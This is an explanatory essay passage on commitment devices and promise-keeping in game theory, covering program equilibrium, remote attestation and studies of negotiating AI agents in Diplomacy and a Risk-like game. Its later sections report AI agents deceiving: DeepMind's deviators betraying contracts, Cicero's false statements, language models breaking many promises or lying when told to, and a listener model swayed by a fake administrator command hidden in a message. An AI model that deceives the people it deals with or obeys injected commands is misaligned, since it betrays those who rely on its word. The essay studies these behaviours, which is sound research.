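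The biggest gap in the shared record is crewed aircraft, which F3548 covers only where someone has marked off airspace for their flight. The FAA's proposal would give drones right of way over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, except near airports, in certain controlled airspace, and over the most densely populated areas. Pilots of those aircraft would have to give way to drones that may be very hard to see. In January 2026, the FAA reopened public comment on this part of the proposal.

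## Commitment devices: irrevocable moves and programs that read each other

An authority that can ground a drone operator gives the operator a reason to keep to its registered plan. An agent can also make an announcement credible without any authority, by giving up its other options. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with observing, in work from 1956 and 1960, that players can do better by using a commitment device.

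In the game of chicken from the section on promises, a car gets 4 if it goes while the other yields, and 1 if it yields while the other goes. Each gets 3 if both yield and 0 if both go. If nothing distinguishes the two cars, each goes half the time in equilibrium. They average 2 each, and both go a quarter of the time.

Now suppose one car visibly can't yield, perhaps because it is going too fast to stop. The other car gets 1 by yielding and 0 by going, so it yields, and the first car gets 4. Losing an option has doubled the first car's payoff. Its announcement "I will go", which was not credible before, now adds nothing to what the other car can see.

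### When both sides commit

Two cars that can't yield get 0 each, so the device fails if both use it. Having it available can also leave both cars worse off. Suppose each car chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to lock itself into going or stay flexible. A locked car gets 4 against a flexible one. A flexible car gets 1 against a locked car and averages 2 against another flexible one. In the equilibrium where both cars are equally likely to lock, each does so two-thirds of the time. Their average payoff falls from 2 without the device to 1.33 with it, and the chance that both go rises from 25% to 47%.

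Each car would do best to lock first and let the other find out in time to react. Writers on AI call this a commitment race and worry that it would push agents to commit before they know enough to do so wisely. Suppose two companies each lock their negotiating program into refusing unfair offers, but one defines a fair deal as equal shares and the other as shares in proportion to costs. The programs might reject every deal, although both companies would prefer either division to no deal.

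One proposed defence against early commitment is to make it unprofitable. Suppose an agent commits to demanding $6 out of $10, and both agents get nothing without a deal. If the second agent accepts with a probability just below 5/6, the first averages slightly less than $5, so it would have done better with an even split. But the second agent averages about $3.33, when it could have had $4 by always accepting. It therefore needs its own commitment to make its refusals credible, and it has to know what a fair share is.

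*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid being influenced by another agent's commitment if it made its own before simulating that agent. The author then reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. A more modest claim remains, that the method would keep a conflict from escalating into disaster if two agents' commitments overlap slightly.

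### When the other side can't see clearly

A commitment also has to be visible. Chicken partly obscures this requirement, because one car going and the other yielding is an equilibrium even without a commitment. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) studies what happens when the second player sees the first player's move imperfectly. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through Bagwell's numerical example. To illustrate it, suppose a leading delivery company chooses a large or medium fleet, and a rival chooses a small or medium one. The leader's payoff is listed first.

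| | Rival chooses small | Rival chooses medium |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses large** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader chooses medium** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the companies choose at the same time, a medium fleet is better for the leader whatever the rival does. So the rival chooses a medium fleet too, and each gets 4. If the leader buys a large fleet first and the rival sees it, the rival does best with a small one (getting 2 rather than 1), and the leader gets 5.

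Now suppose the rival's information about the leader's fleet is correct 99% of the time. If the rival were certain that the leader would choose a large fleet, it would dismiss any report of a medium one as an error and choose a small fleet. The leader could then choose a medium fleet and get 6, so the rival would be wrong to be certain. The only equilibrium in which neither company randomizes gives them 4 each, as if the rival had seen nothing. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

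Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that this conclusion holds only if we ignore equilibria in which players randomize. In one such equilibrium of Turocy's example, the leader chooses a large fleet 99% of the time. A report of a medium fleet is then as likely to be true as false, so the rival can't dismiss it and responds with a medium fleet about half the time. This is enough to deter the leader from choosing a medium fleet more often. The leader's average payoff is 4.99, almost the full value of a perfectly visible commitment. An equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the information is at least 75% accurate.

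In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) similarly found that in nearly all games with larger groups, at least one outcome that is possible with perfect observation remains approximately possible with a little noise. But the equilibrium where the leader gets 4 also remains, and the companies might end up there.

Observing another agent can also use resources, such as the computing time needed to inspect its program. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if observing the leader reduces the follower's payoff even slightly, commitment loses its value in many standard games. A follower that is sure what it will find has no reason to look, and an unobserved leader then has no reason to do what the follower expects. Commitment regains its value in models where players are not fully rational.

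A commitment that an agent can secretly undo is only an announcement. Suppose a car broadcasts that it has disabled its yielding software, but its manufacturer can restore the software with a wireless update. If the other car keeps going, restoring the software raises the first car's payoff from 0 to 1, so the other car has reason not to rely on it staying disabled. A physical lock would be more convincing, but it would also prevent the car from yielding to a child in the road.

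### Commitments with conditions

Susan's deposit in the first section was a bad idea if she made it alone, because it bound her whatever Roberto did. In the prisoner's dilemma, she needs a commitment that binds her to high effort only if Roberto does the same.

Conditional promises can contradict each other, however, or leave the outcome open. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises. If Susan and Roberto each promise to match the other's effort, they keep their promises whether both work or both slack, so the promises don't determine which they do.

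To avoid this, each player's commitment can depend on the other's commitment instead of the other's action. If each shop promises to undercut the price in the other's advertisement, both sell at $450 and keep their promises.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied the same idea to software. Each player submits a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz used a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. (R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described such programs in the 1980s.)

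The table shows the payoffs when Susan and Roberto each submit either this program, called Match, or one that ignores the other's text. Susan's payoff is listed first.

| | Roberto: Match | Roberto: always work | Roberto: always slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Susan: Match** | 7, 7 | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |
| **Susan: always work** | 5, 8 | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan: always slack** | 6, 6 | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

If Roberto submits Match, Susan gets 7 by submitting it too. If she submits any other text, his program slacks and she gets at most 6. The same is true for Roberto, so two copies of Match are in equilibrium and both players work hard. In this table, Match never does worse than either alternative. But if both players submit a program that always slacks, neither gains by switching alone, so the bad outcome is still an equilibrium.

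Match only compares texts and never runs the other program, so it always finishes. The published program both announces what Susan will do and does it, so once she has submitted Match, she can't promise one thing and do another.

### What conditional commitments can sustain

Kalai and colleagues proved what they call a commitment folk theorem, named after a family of older results about repeated games. It applies to any game with two players and a finite number of actions. The theorem covers every outcome that gives each player, on average, at least as much as that player could get if the other did everything possible to keep its payoff down. A single set of commitment devices can make each of these outcomes an equilibrium.

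The devices are voluntary, because either player can decline to commit and play the original game. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, a flexible lawyer or no lawyer. Flexible lawyers cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, they settle amicably.

Susan can always get at least 6 by slacking, and Roberto can keep her from getting more by slacking too. The theorem therefore covers every feasible outcome that gives each of them at least 6. Both working hard qualifies, with 7 each. So does tossing a coin to decide whether both work or only Roberto does. Susan averages 7.5 under this arrangement, while Roberto averages 6, the same as if neither had worked. If Susan's device slacks whenever Roberto refuses the arrangement, he can't gain by refusing.

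The theorem thus supports unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that he had "very mixed feelings" about such results because many of the outcomes they allow are very bad. Having so many equilibria also makes it harder for players to settle on the same one. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same contract.

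They expect cheap talk to solve this problem. Susan can credibly tell Roberto which contract she will sign, because neither gains anything if they sign different ones.

Some of these outcomes need a coin toss that neither player can rig. For example, two cars, A and B, must decide which goes first, where going first is worth 2 and yielding is worth 1. Each submits a sealed number, either 1 or 2. Car A goes first if the numbers match, and car B goes first if they differ. A car that picks its number at random has an even chance of going first whatever the other does, so each can secure an average of 1.5.

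As a seal, each car could publish a large number that it made by multiplying either two or three primes. In practice, nobody else can tell which until the car reveals the factors, and then anyone can check them.

In an earlier folk theorem proved by Tennenholtz, programs randomize separately. Joint lotteries can do much better. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, two players can each fight over a prize or give it up. A player who fights alone gets 10, two who fight can expect about 2 each, and if both give up they get nothing. The best equal outcome with separate randomization is 3⅛ each. A joint lottery that picks one player to give up raises this to an average of 5 each.

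These results assume that players know each other's payoffs, but a car usually doesn't know how urgently another needs to merge. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that reveal private information only under certain conditions. For example, a car might reveal its urgency only to cars whose programs don't exploit it. But this would help with exaggerated requests only if the device revealed the car's actual urgency, not just the urgency it claims.

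### Two repairs for exact matching

Two programmers working separately will almost never write identical code. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch points out that adding a comment, which doesn't change what a program does, is enough to make an exact-match program defect. An extra space would do the same. If a delivery company corrected one line of its software, its partners' exact-match programs would stop cooperating with it.

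*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A program could carry a list of other programs to cooperate with, but someone would have to decide in advance which ones to include.

It would be better to respond to what the other program does than to how its programmer wrote it. A program could run the other and copy its choice, but if both do this, each has to run the other before it can answer, and neither finishes.

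Barasz and colleagues replace running the other program with proving something about it. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the other program's text, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. Two FairBots seem to face the same circle, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem gets them out of it:

1. Suppose there were a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program would find it and would therefore cooperate.
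2. The logical system can follow this reasoning, so it can prove the statement "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
3. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove such a statement can also prove its conclusion. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists, and both programs find it.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different logical systems, but the outcome depends on what they try to prove. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld points out that "cooperate" and "defect" are just labels in the logic. By the same argument, two programs that cooperate unless they find a proof that the other defects would both defect.

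FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its logical system proves only true statements. But it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn more. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

A search for proofs could go on forever, so a real program has to stop somewhere, perhaps after checking every proof of up to a million characters. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches. Two programs that search this way still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

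Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to running the other program and used chance to keep the two programs from running each other forever. With a small probability, say 5%, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its choice.

If Susan and Roberto both submit this program, hers usually runs his, which usually runs another copy of hers, and so on, until one of them takes the 5% option. The chain is 20 programs long on average. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the choice of the one it ran, so both players always work hard.

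If Susan instead submits a program that always slacks, Roberto's program works only 5% of the time. She gets 8 when it works and 6 when it doesn't, for an average of 6.1 instead of 7. With these payoffs, slacking gains her nothing as long as the probability of immediate cooperation is no more than 50%. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move.

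Programmers who choose different repairs can still cooperate. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), Oesterheld proved that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other, and that both cooperate with PrudentBot after a small change to PrudentBot's test. None of them achieves cooperation with an exact-match program.

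Simulation is harder in larger groups. Suppose two players must act together to punish a third, Alice, who occasionally cheats at random. Each simulates her with its own random numbers, so one may find her cheating while the other finds her cooperating, and they fail to punish her together. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) proved a folk theorem for simulating programs that share a source of random numbers. Without a shared source, such programs can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

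### Language models that write the programs

In one tournament for programs that read each other, held around 2014, many entries searched the other program's text for particular words. As Oesterheld recalls it, the winning program contained such words but defected anyway. The words were cheap talk, even inside its code, because they didn't affect what the program did.

Language models can now write and read these programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models understand them. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88.0% correct when the code had its comments removed and the strategies' names disguised. It still got 84.2% right when all the names in the code were replaced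 with meaningless strings.

The models made more mistakes with strategies that involve chance. The test is also easier than playing a program game, because the opponent in the test always cooperated. In a program game, the other program may read the player's program and respond to it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the language model Kimi K2 write Python programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each agent wrote a program that received the other program's code and played a ten-round game against it. Before writing its next program, an agent could read the other's previous program and the history of play.

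The two games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. Each player has a color and loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of that color. The researchers told some agents to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. All three types generally did best against the cooperative agents, which lost some points to the others but were not badly exploited.

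In a model where the more successful types became more common over time, the agents told only to maximize their score took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

The programs examined each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents dropped the code-reading parts and settled on simple programs that responded to the other player's past moves, much like tit for tat. Over ten rounds, players can reward and punish each other without reading any code. The experiment is therefore good evidence that language models can write sensible strategies, but weak evidence that readable code made them cooperate. A one-round game would be a better test, because players would have no past moves to respond to.

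### Why published weights are not enough

In that experiment, the language model wrote a short program, which then played the game. Many language-model agents instead choose each action by running a neural network, whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. Publishing these weights would not make such an agent transparent in the way the theorems assume.

Exact matching would work for two agents with the same weights, instructions and supporting software. But agents that represent different companies will at least have different instructions, and a single added sentence might change what an agent does.

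FairBot's method would require a proof that covers the whole network. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer think proving such things about a large network's output is difficult and perhaps impossible. Without a written rule for when to cooperate, a proof has no obvious starting point.

Simulation is more promising, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the network. However, the test has to use the same instructions, memory and incoming data as the real agent. Even if the agent breaks no promises in 300 realistic tests, its true rate of breaking them could still be about 1%. The network might also behave differently on an unusual input that nobody tried.

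Oesterheld expects that agents usually won't see each other's full source code, partly because companies have secrets to protect. Seeing less might even help by reducing the number of bad equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues have studied programs that learn only how similar they are to each other, and in some cases only good equilibria remain.

An agent could also use its neural network to write a short program and let that program decide, as the agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment did. Others could read and test the program without understanding the network. This would suit narrow decisions, such as which of two cars yields, better than a long negotiation in which the program's author can't anticipate every offer.

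### Proving which program is running

A readable program is useful only if it makes the agent's decision. Tennenholtz assumes that both players' programs run on a shared computer. If each agent uses its own computer, an agent could publish a cooperative program and run a different one.

The agents could have a neutral company run both programs. Or they could use remote attestation, in which a protected chip reports what software a computer has loaded. The chip calculates a hash of the program, a short value that would almost certainly be different if anyone had changed even one character. It then signs the hash, together with a random number that the other agent has just sent, using a secret key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The random number prevents the computer from reusing an old report. The other agent checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published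 program.

Attestation moves the trust to the chip's manufacturer, and it fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key. It also doesn't show that a program's inputs are true. A car could run exactly the program it published but feed it a false position, and so claim priority it doesn't deserve. Every software update changes the program's fingerprint, so other agents need a trustworthy way to learn which new versions still keep the old commitments.

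The program's answer must also control what happens. Tennenholtz notes that one computer can run the programs while another carries out their decisions. A car could run the published program, get the answer "yield", and leave other software in charge of the brakes. To rule this out, the attestation would have to cover all the software that can override the program. For a decision about money, the program could instead hold the deposit itself, so nobody can withdraw it except under the published rules.

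## Negotiating agents in the board game Diplomacy

The rules of the board game Diplomacy don't enforce agreements. Players also can't read one another's programs or hand over a deposit, so they have to rely on talk and their memory of who has kept their word. Seven players, each running a European power before the First World War, compete for 34 supply centers, and the first to control 18 of them wins. Each turn, they negotiate, mostly in private, then write orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them all at the same time.

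Players need help from others because two units of equal strength block each other. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives an example in which a red unit in Burgundy and a blue unit in Gascony both try to enter Paris, and neither gets in. If a second red unit in Picardy supports the first, red takes Paris. The supporting unit can belong to another player, so players spend much of their time asking for support, promising it, and promising not to attack.

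Within a single turn, a promise not to attack usually fails both tests from the stag hunt. A neighbor that believes the promise will move its units away from the border, which makes attacking more attractive. A player that plans to attack also has reason to want its promise believed. If such promises are worth anything, it is because the game continues and everyone can see afterwards which orders each player gave.

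### Contracts between DeepMind's agents

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) started with agents that already played the game without talking. These agents had learned from human games and then from playing many more themselves, and could estimate each player's chance of winning from any position. The researchers gave them a way to agree on contracts, each limiting the orders two players may give in the next turn.

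Agents negotiated under two protocols. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract available is a peace contract, which bars each player from moving into the other's provinces or supply centers, or helping anyone else to do so. It takes effect if both players propose it. Under the Propose-Choose protocol, each player can offer every other player one contract that fixes all the orders both of them will give. Each player then picks one contract from those it has offered or received, and two players have a deal only if they pick the same one.

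An agent judges a contract by simulating the next turn with and without it. Under Propose-Choose, it looks for the contract with the highest product of the two players' gains, known as the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose one contract would raise the agent's chance of winning by 5 percentage points and the other player's by 1, while a second would raise them by 3 and 2. The second has the higher product (6 against 5), although its total is lower. The other player is also more likely to accept it.

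At first the contracts were binding, so no agent could give an order that its contract forbade. Kramár and colleagues then let agents break contracts, and tested two kinds of deviator. A Simple Deviator agrees to contracts and then chooses its orders as if it hadn't. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, and compares the best orders it can find that keep the contract with the best it can find that break it. It breaks the contract if doing so looks even slightly better.

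They also built two defenses. A Binary Negotiator makes no more contracts with a player that has broken one with it. A Sanctioning Agent tries to make that player lose, by choosing the orders with the highest value of

*own chance of winning* − *α* × *deviator's chance of winning*

with *α* set to 1. Finally, the researchers tuned a Learned Deviator to pick the best moment to betray Sanctioning Agents. The table shows how the groups did against one another, in at least 10,000 games for each mix of players.

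| Match-up | Result |
|---|---|
| **Negotiators against silent agents, with binding contracts** | Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often (Propose-Choose) or 1.56 times as often (Mutual Proposal) |
| **Conditional Deviators against agents that always kept contracts** | Deviators won two to three times as often |
| **Conditional Deviators against Binary Negotiators** | Deviators had a much smaller advantage, or none |
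| **Conditional Deviators against Sanctioning Agents** | Deviators won much less often when Sanctioning Agents outnumbered them |
| **One Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents** | The deviator won 1.7% more often (Mutual Proposal) or 1.0% more often (Propose-Choose) |

### What punishment achieved and what it cost

A Conditional Deviator breaks contracts for tiny gains, so it makes enemies early and has to play most of the game against them. When those enemies attack it, it loses territory as well as future deals, which explains why sanctions worked better than just ignoring it.

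Punishing a deviator lowers the punisher's own chance of winning. Suppose a Sanctioning Agent can choose orders that give it a 16% chance of winning and the deviator 20%, or orders that give each of them 15%. It picks the second, because 15 − 15 is more than 16 − 20. The punisher loses 1 percentage point and the deviator loses 5, and the other five players share those 6 points without punishing anyone. Each agent therefore does better if another agent does the punishing.

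Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is close to an equilibrium but not at one. If the agents went on learning, some might stop punishing because it put them at a disadvantage, or start breaking contracts. Bachrach and Kramár suggest that agents might need to meet in several games, or have a reputation system, to sustain cooperation.

The Learned Deviator keeps every contract until the gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. In the games where it broke a contract, it did so on average in turn 82 of 101 under Mutual Proposal and turn 93 of 110 under Propose-Choose. It won about 53% of those games, but it had waited until it was likely to win. Across all games, it kept 99.8% and 99.7% of its contracts under the two protocols, respectively. Overall, it won only 1.7% more often, which means about 14.5%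 of games instead of 14.3% if every game has one winner.

The reputation condition for lying cars would predict this, since a player that betrays a partner near the end has few turns left to suffer the consequences. Human players also sometimes keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game.

The experiment is good evidence that punishment can keep self-interested agents honest, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The contracts were exact, and they restricted the orders an agent could give, not the results of those orders, so an honest agent could never break one by accident. Every agent could also see every order. A car that signals for a gap in traffic has none of these advantages, so even its sincere agreements often fail.

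The researchers also tuned the deviator by playing more than 40,000 games at each setting, which gave it plenty of opportunity to learn the effects of punishment. An agent that had never played against a Sanctioning Agent would have no such experience to deter it, and the contracts did not warn that breaking them would be punished.

### Cicero and its plans

DeepMind's agents exchanged formal contracts, but people playing Diplomacy negotiate in ordinary language. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Meta's agent Cicero, which could do this too. Cicero combined a planning program with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

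Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The league allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn. Nobody told the other players during the games that one participant was a machine. One player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game, but nobody identified Cicero.

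Before Cicero wrote a message, its planning program chose orders for Cicero and for the recipient, and the language model then wrote the message to fit them. The orders chosen for Cicero were the ones it currently planned to give. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this design because it made Cicero as honest as possible and helped it coordinate with allies, although it risked revealing plans to enemies. They describe the resulting conversation as "largely honest and helpful".

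Cicero treated other players' promises more cautiously. It predicted each player's orders from the conversation so far and from what that player would gain by breaking a promise, without using a lie detector. In one example, Cicero, playing France, proposed a truce to England. When England agreed to withdraw if France did too, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would do so, and pulled back. When England asked for a much larger withdrawal, Cicero moved its fleet away but left its armies on the coast.

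### How an honest plan becomes a broken promise

Cicero made a new plan every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it carried out the latest one. Suppose it tells England that it will withdraw its fleet, and it plans to do so at the time. Germany then offers to support an attack on England. Cicero recalculates, finds that attacking is now better, and attacks. Cicero described its plan accurately and later changed it, but England loses just as much as if Cicero had lied.

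An honest player could write to England again and withdraw the promise, but Cicero was unlikely to do this. To avoid giving away its plans, it filtered out messages that would lower the expected value of its intended orders, and warning the victim of an attack would normally lower it. The design therefore discouraged Cicero from lying about its current plans, but also from correcting earlier statements that were no longer true.

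What Cicero had said did have some influence on its final orders. It chose the orders with the highest value of

*expected result* + 0.003 × ln(*probability that a person would give these orders after the same conversation*)

Suppose a person would be 100 times as likely to keep a promise as to break it. Keeping it is then worth an extra 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014, to Cicero. If the expected result is measured as a share of the total score, from 0 to 1, Cicero would break the promise whenever doing so raised its expected share by more than 1.4 percentage points.

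Some of its messages were also simply wrong. Experts who checked drafts in 126 situations found that 93% were consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% of those from a language model that didn't receive the plan or the position on the board. A second filter, designed to remove drafts that contradicted the plan, caught 65% of them in another test while discarding 24% of all drafts. If these figures carried over to real games, about 3% of the messages Cicero sent would have contradicted its plan, or around four per game.

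### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

In *AI deception* (2024), a survey of deceptive behavior by AI systems, Peter Park and colleagues rejected Meta's description. In their main example, Cicero was playing France. It agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend it if anyone invaded the North Sea. Because the agreement with Germany came first, they argue, Cicero can't have made an honest promise and later changed its mind. They call this premeditated deception.

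The example rules out re-planning as a complete defense of Cicero, but the order of the messages doesn't establish that Cicero planned to deceive England. The promise could have been one of the messages that contradicted its plan, or it could have concerned a later turn. Cicero's planning program chose orders only for the current turn, and a model that imitated human players supplied the orders for later turns. People often lie in Diplomacy, so a promise about next year could sound sincere without any plan behind it.

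Another of Park's examples fits this explanation. After an outage of about ten minutes, Cicero told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This is the kind of false statement a model trained on people's chat might produce, and it served no plan in the game.

Meta's claim and Park's examples are partly compatible, because an agent can be largely honest and still tell some damaging lies. Settling the matter would require counting how many of Cicero's promises matched its plan when it made them and, more important to an ally, how many it kept. The 93% figure is a partial estimate of the first count, based on a small sample of messages that never reached a player.

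Later games cast doubt on how much Cicero's messages contributed to its success. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. They separated the tactical content of messages from general conversation and asked players to mark messages they thought were deceptive. Cicero consistently outplayed people but was weaker at deception and persuasion, and the researchers concluded that it relied on strategy. Its victories therefore show that a fairly honest agent can win at Diplomacy, but they are weak evidence that honesty helped.

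*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's reward model, which estimates how good an outcome is for each player, to warn listeners about proposals that are likely to be deceptive. The method flags proposals where the speaker would gain from deceiving and the listener would lose. This can reveal an incentive to lie, but many speakers with that incentive keep their word.

### Language models at the Diplomacy board

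Cicero needed training on tens of thousands of human games with conversations. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) showed that general-purpose language models can now play without special training when given a written description of the board and a list of legal moves. They had each of four models play France in eight games and tracked the promises it made. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises, and another compared them with the model's next orders.

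The share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. In simpler games with a single move, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, found that models deviated from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios. In Diplomacy, much depended on the kind of promise:

| Broken promises | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
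|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not to interfere** | 10.4% | 25.3% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| **Not to attack each other** | 18.9% | 34.1% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| **To attack someone together** | 59.8% | 62.3% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| **To support another unit** | 65.8% | 74.4% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models recognize which promises would restrict them most and break those. Incompetence could produce much the same pattern, because a model can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing but must write the right order to keep a promise of support. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of orders as invalid, and models had particular trouble with support orders. The count treats any failure to carry out a promised action as a broken promise, so it measures deviation from promises, whether or not the model intended to deceive.

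The judging was also rough. On 50 messages, three copies of GPT-4o with different randomness settings agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes.

Kimi-K2 broke more promises than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but this didn't clearly help it score higher. An earlier version of the study (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) lists scores that combine survival, supply centers and early victory. Kimi-K2 averaged 40.6 and Gemini 39.5, a difference well within the margin of error. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini but broken each kind at its own usual rate, it would still have broken about 48% of them, so making riskier promises was not the main reason it broke more.

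Negotiating may have held back one strong player, OpenAI's o3. It beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when neither could negotiate, but by only 0.65 when both could. Duffy and colleagues had suspected that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. The smaller margin is consistent with that, but it could also mean that Kimi-K2 gained more from negotiating.

Some models are easy to fool as listeners. In another experiment, Turkey had to win over players who all regarded it as an enemy, and Mistral-Small played every listener. Lies improved a listener's attitude toward Turkey in 11% of attempts, while a fake administrator's command hidden in the message did so in 31%. The command gave the listener no reason to believe Turkey, so training a model to follow instructions can evidently create a weakness that game theory doesn't cover.

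### People and models in a conquest game

Diplomacy is so complicated that weak play can hide what negotiation contributes. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler game based on Risk, with four players and 12 territories. Each player has a secret objective of controlling two particular regions, and the first to achieve theirs wins. Players can negotiate privately once per turn, send troops to help one another, and break any agreement.

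Forty people played 82 games, each against three language-model agents. The researchers then ran games from the same starting positions with agents only. They compared the agents' later moves with what the agents had agreed to, and used GPT-5.2 to judge whether an agent had tried to deceive, based on the messages and the agents' private explanations. People gave no private explanations, so there is no deception figure for them.

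| | Agreements kept | Negotiations with deception | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 65.4% | | 41.5% |
| **Mix of six models** | 70.2% | 20.2% | 22.0% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 77.7% | 31.2% | 44.6% |

O'Neill and colleagues call people significantly less reliable than the agents. That holds for the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the gap between people and the mix of models could easily be chance (*p* = 0.43). People also promised less, offering troops in about one in 16 deals, compared with more than one in three for the mixed models.

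Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived more often than the average agent and also kept more of its agreements. An agent can do both by hiding its objective or giving a false reason for a deal and then doing what it agreed to. A partner that checks only whether promises are kept would rate such an agent as highly reliable.

The researchers next added one piece of advice to an agent's instructions and tested it from 162 starting positions.

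| Added advice | Agreements kept | Negotiations with deception | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 70.6% | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| **Deceive when necessary** | 62.2% | 83.0% | 32.7% |
| **Propose deals that favor you** | 63.9% | 30.3% | 30.9% |
| **Ask for troops** | 69.6% | 22.9% | 30.9% |
| **Keep to one partner** | 77.0% | 7.4% | 16.7% |

Agents that could not negotiate won only 12.3% of games, so talk was valuable even though nothing enforced it. Telling an agent to deceive raised its chance of winning by about half, but asking for troops worked almost as well, with hardly any extra deception. Advice to drive a harder bargain, which didn't mention lying, made agents more deceptive and less reliable.

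Among the agents that negotiated, those that kept to one partner were the most honest and the least successful, although their drop in wins could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). An agent that returns to the same partner every turn has more to lose by cheating, as the reputation condition implies, but it gives up the chance to play its rivals off against each other.

Betrayal carries less risk in this game than in Diplomacy. Players see only the territories they hold or border and the actions that involve them, so a player that breaks an agreement with one opponent can usually negotiate with the next without that opponent knowing about it. Every agent also received instructions that deals were flexible and non-binding. The agents still kept about 70% of their agreements, even though they had permission to break them and little reason to fear the consequences. O'Neill and colleagues propose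 that future versions penalize broken deals, for example by taking away troops.

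## Language models that announce one move and play another

In Diplomacy and the conquest game, an agent may break a promise because the position has changed or because it plays badly. The reason is much clearer in simpler games with known payoffs, where anyone can calculate whether the agent gained by breaking its promise. Taylor and Bergen (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* that models often misstate their intended actions when this is useful to them. Two linked experiments in 2026 examined who gains when a model breaks its word and whether it planned to break it.

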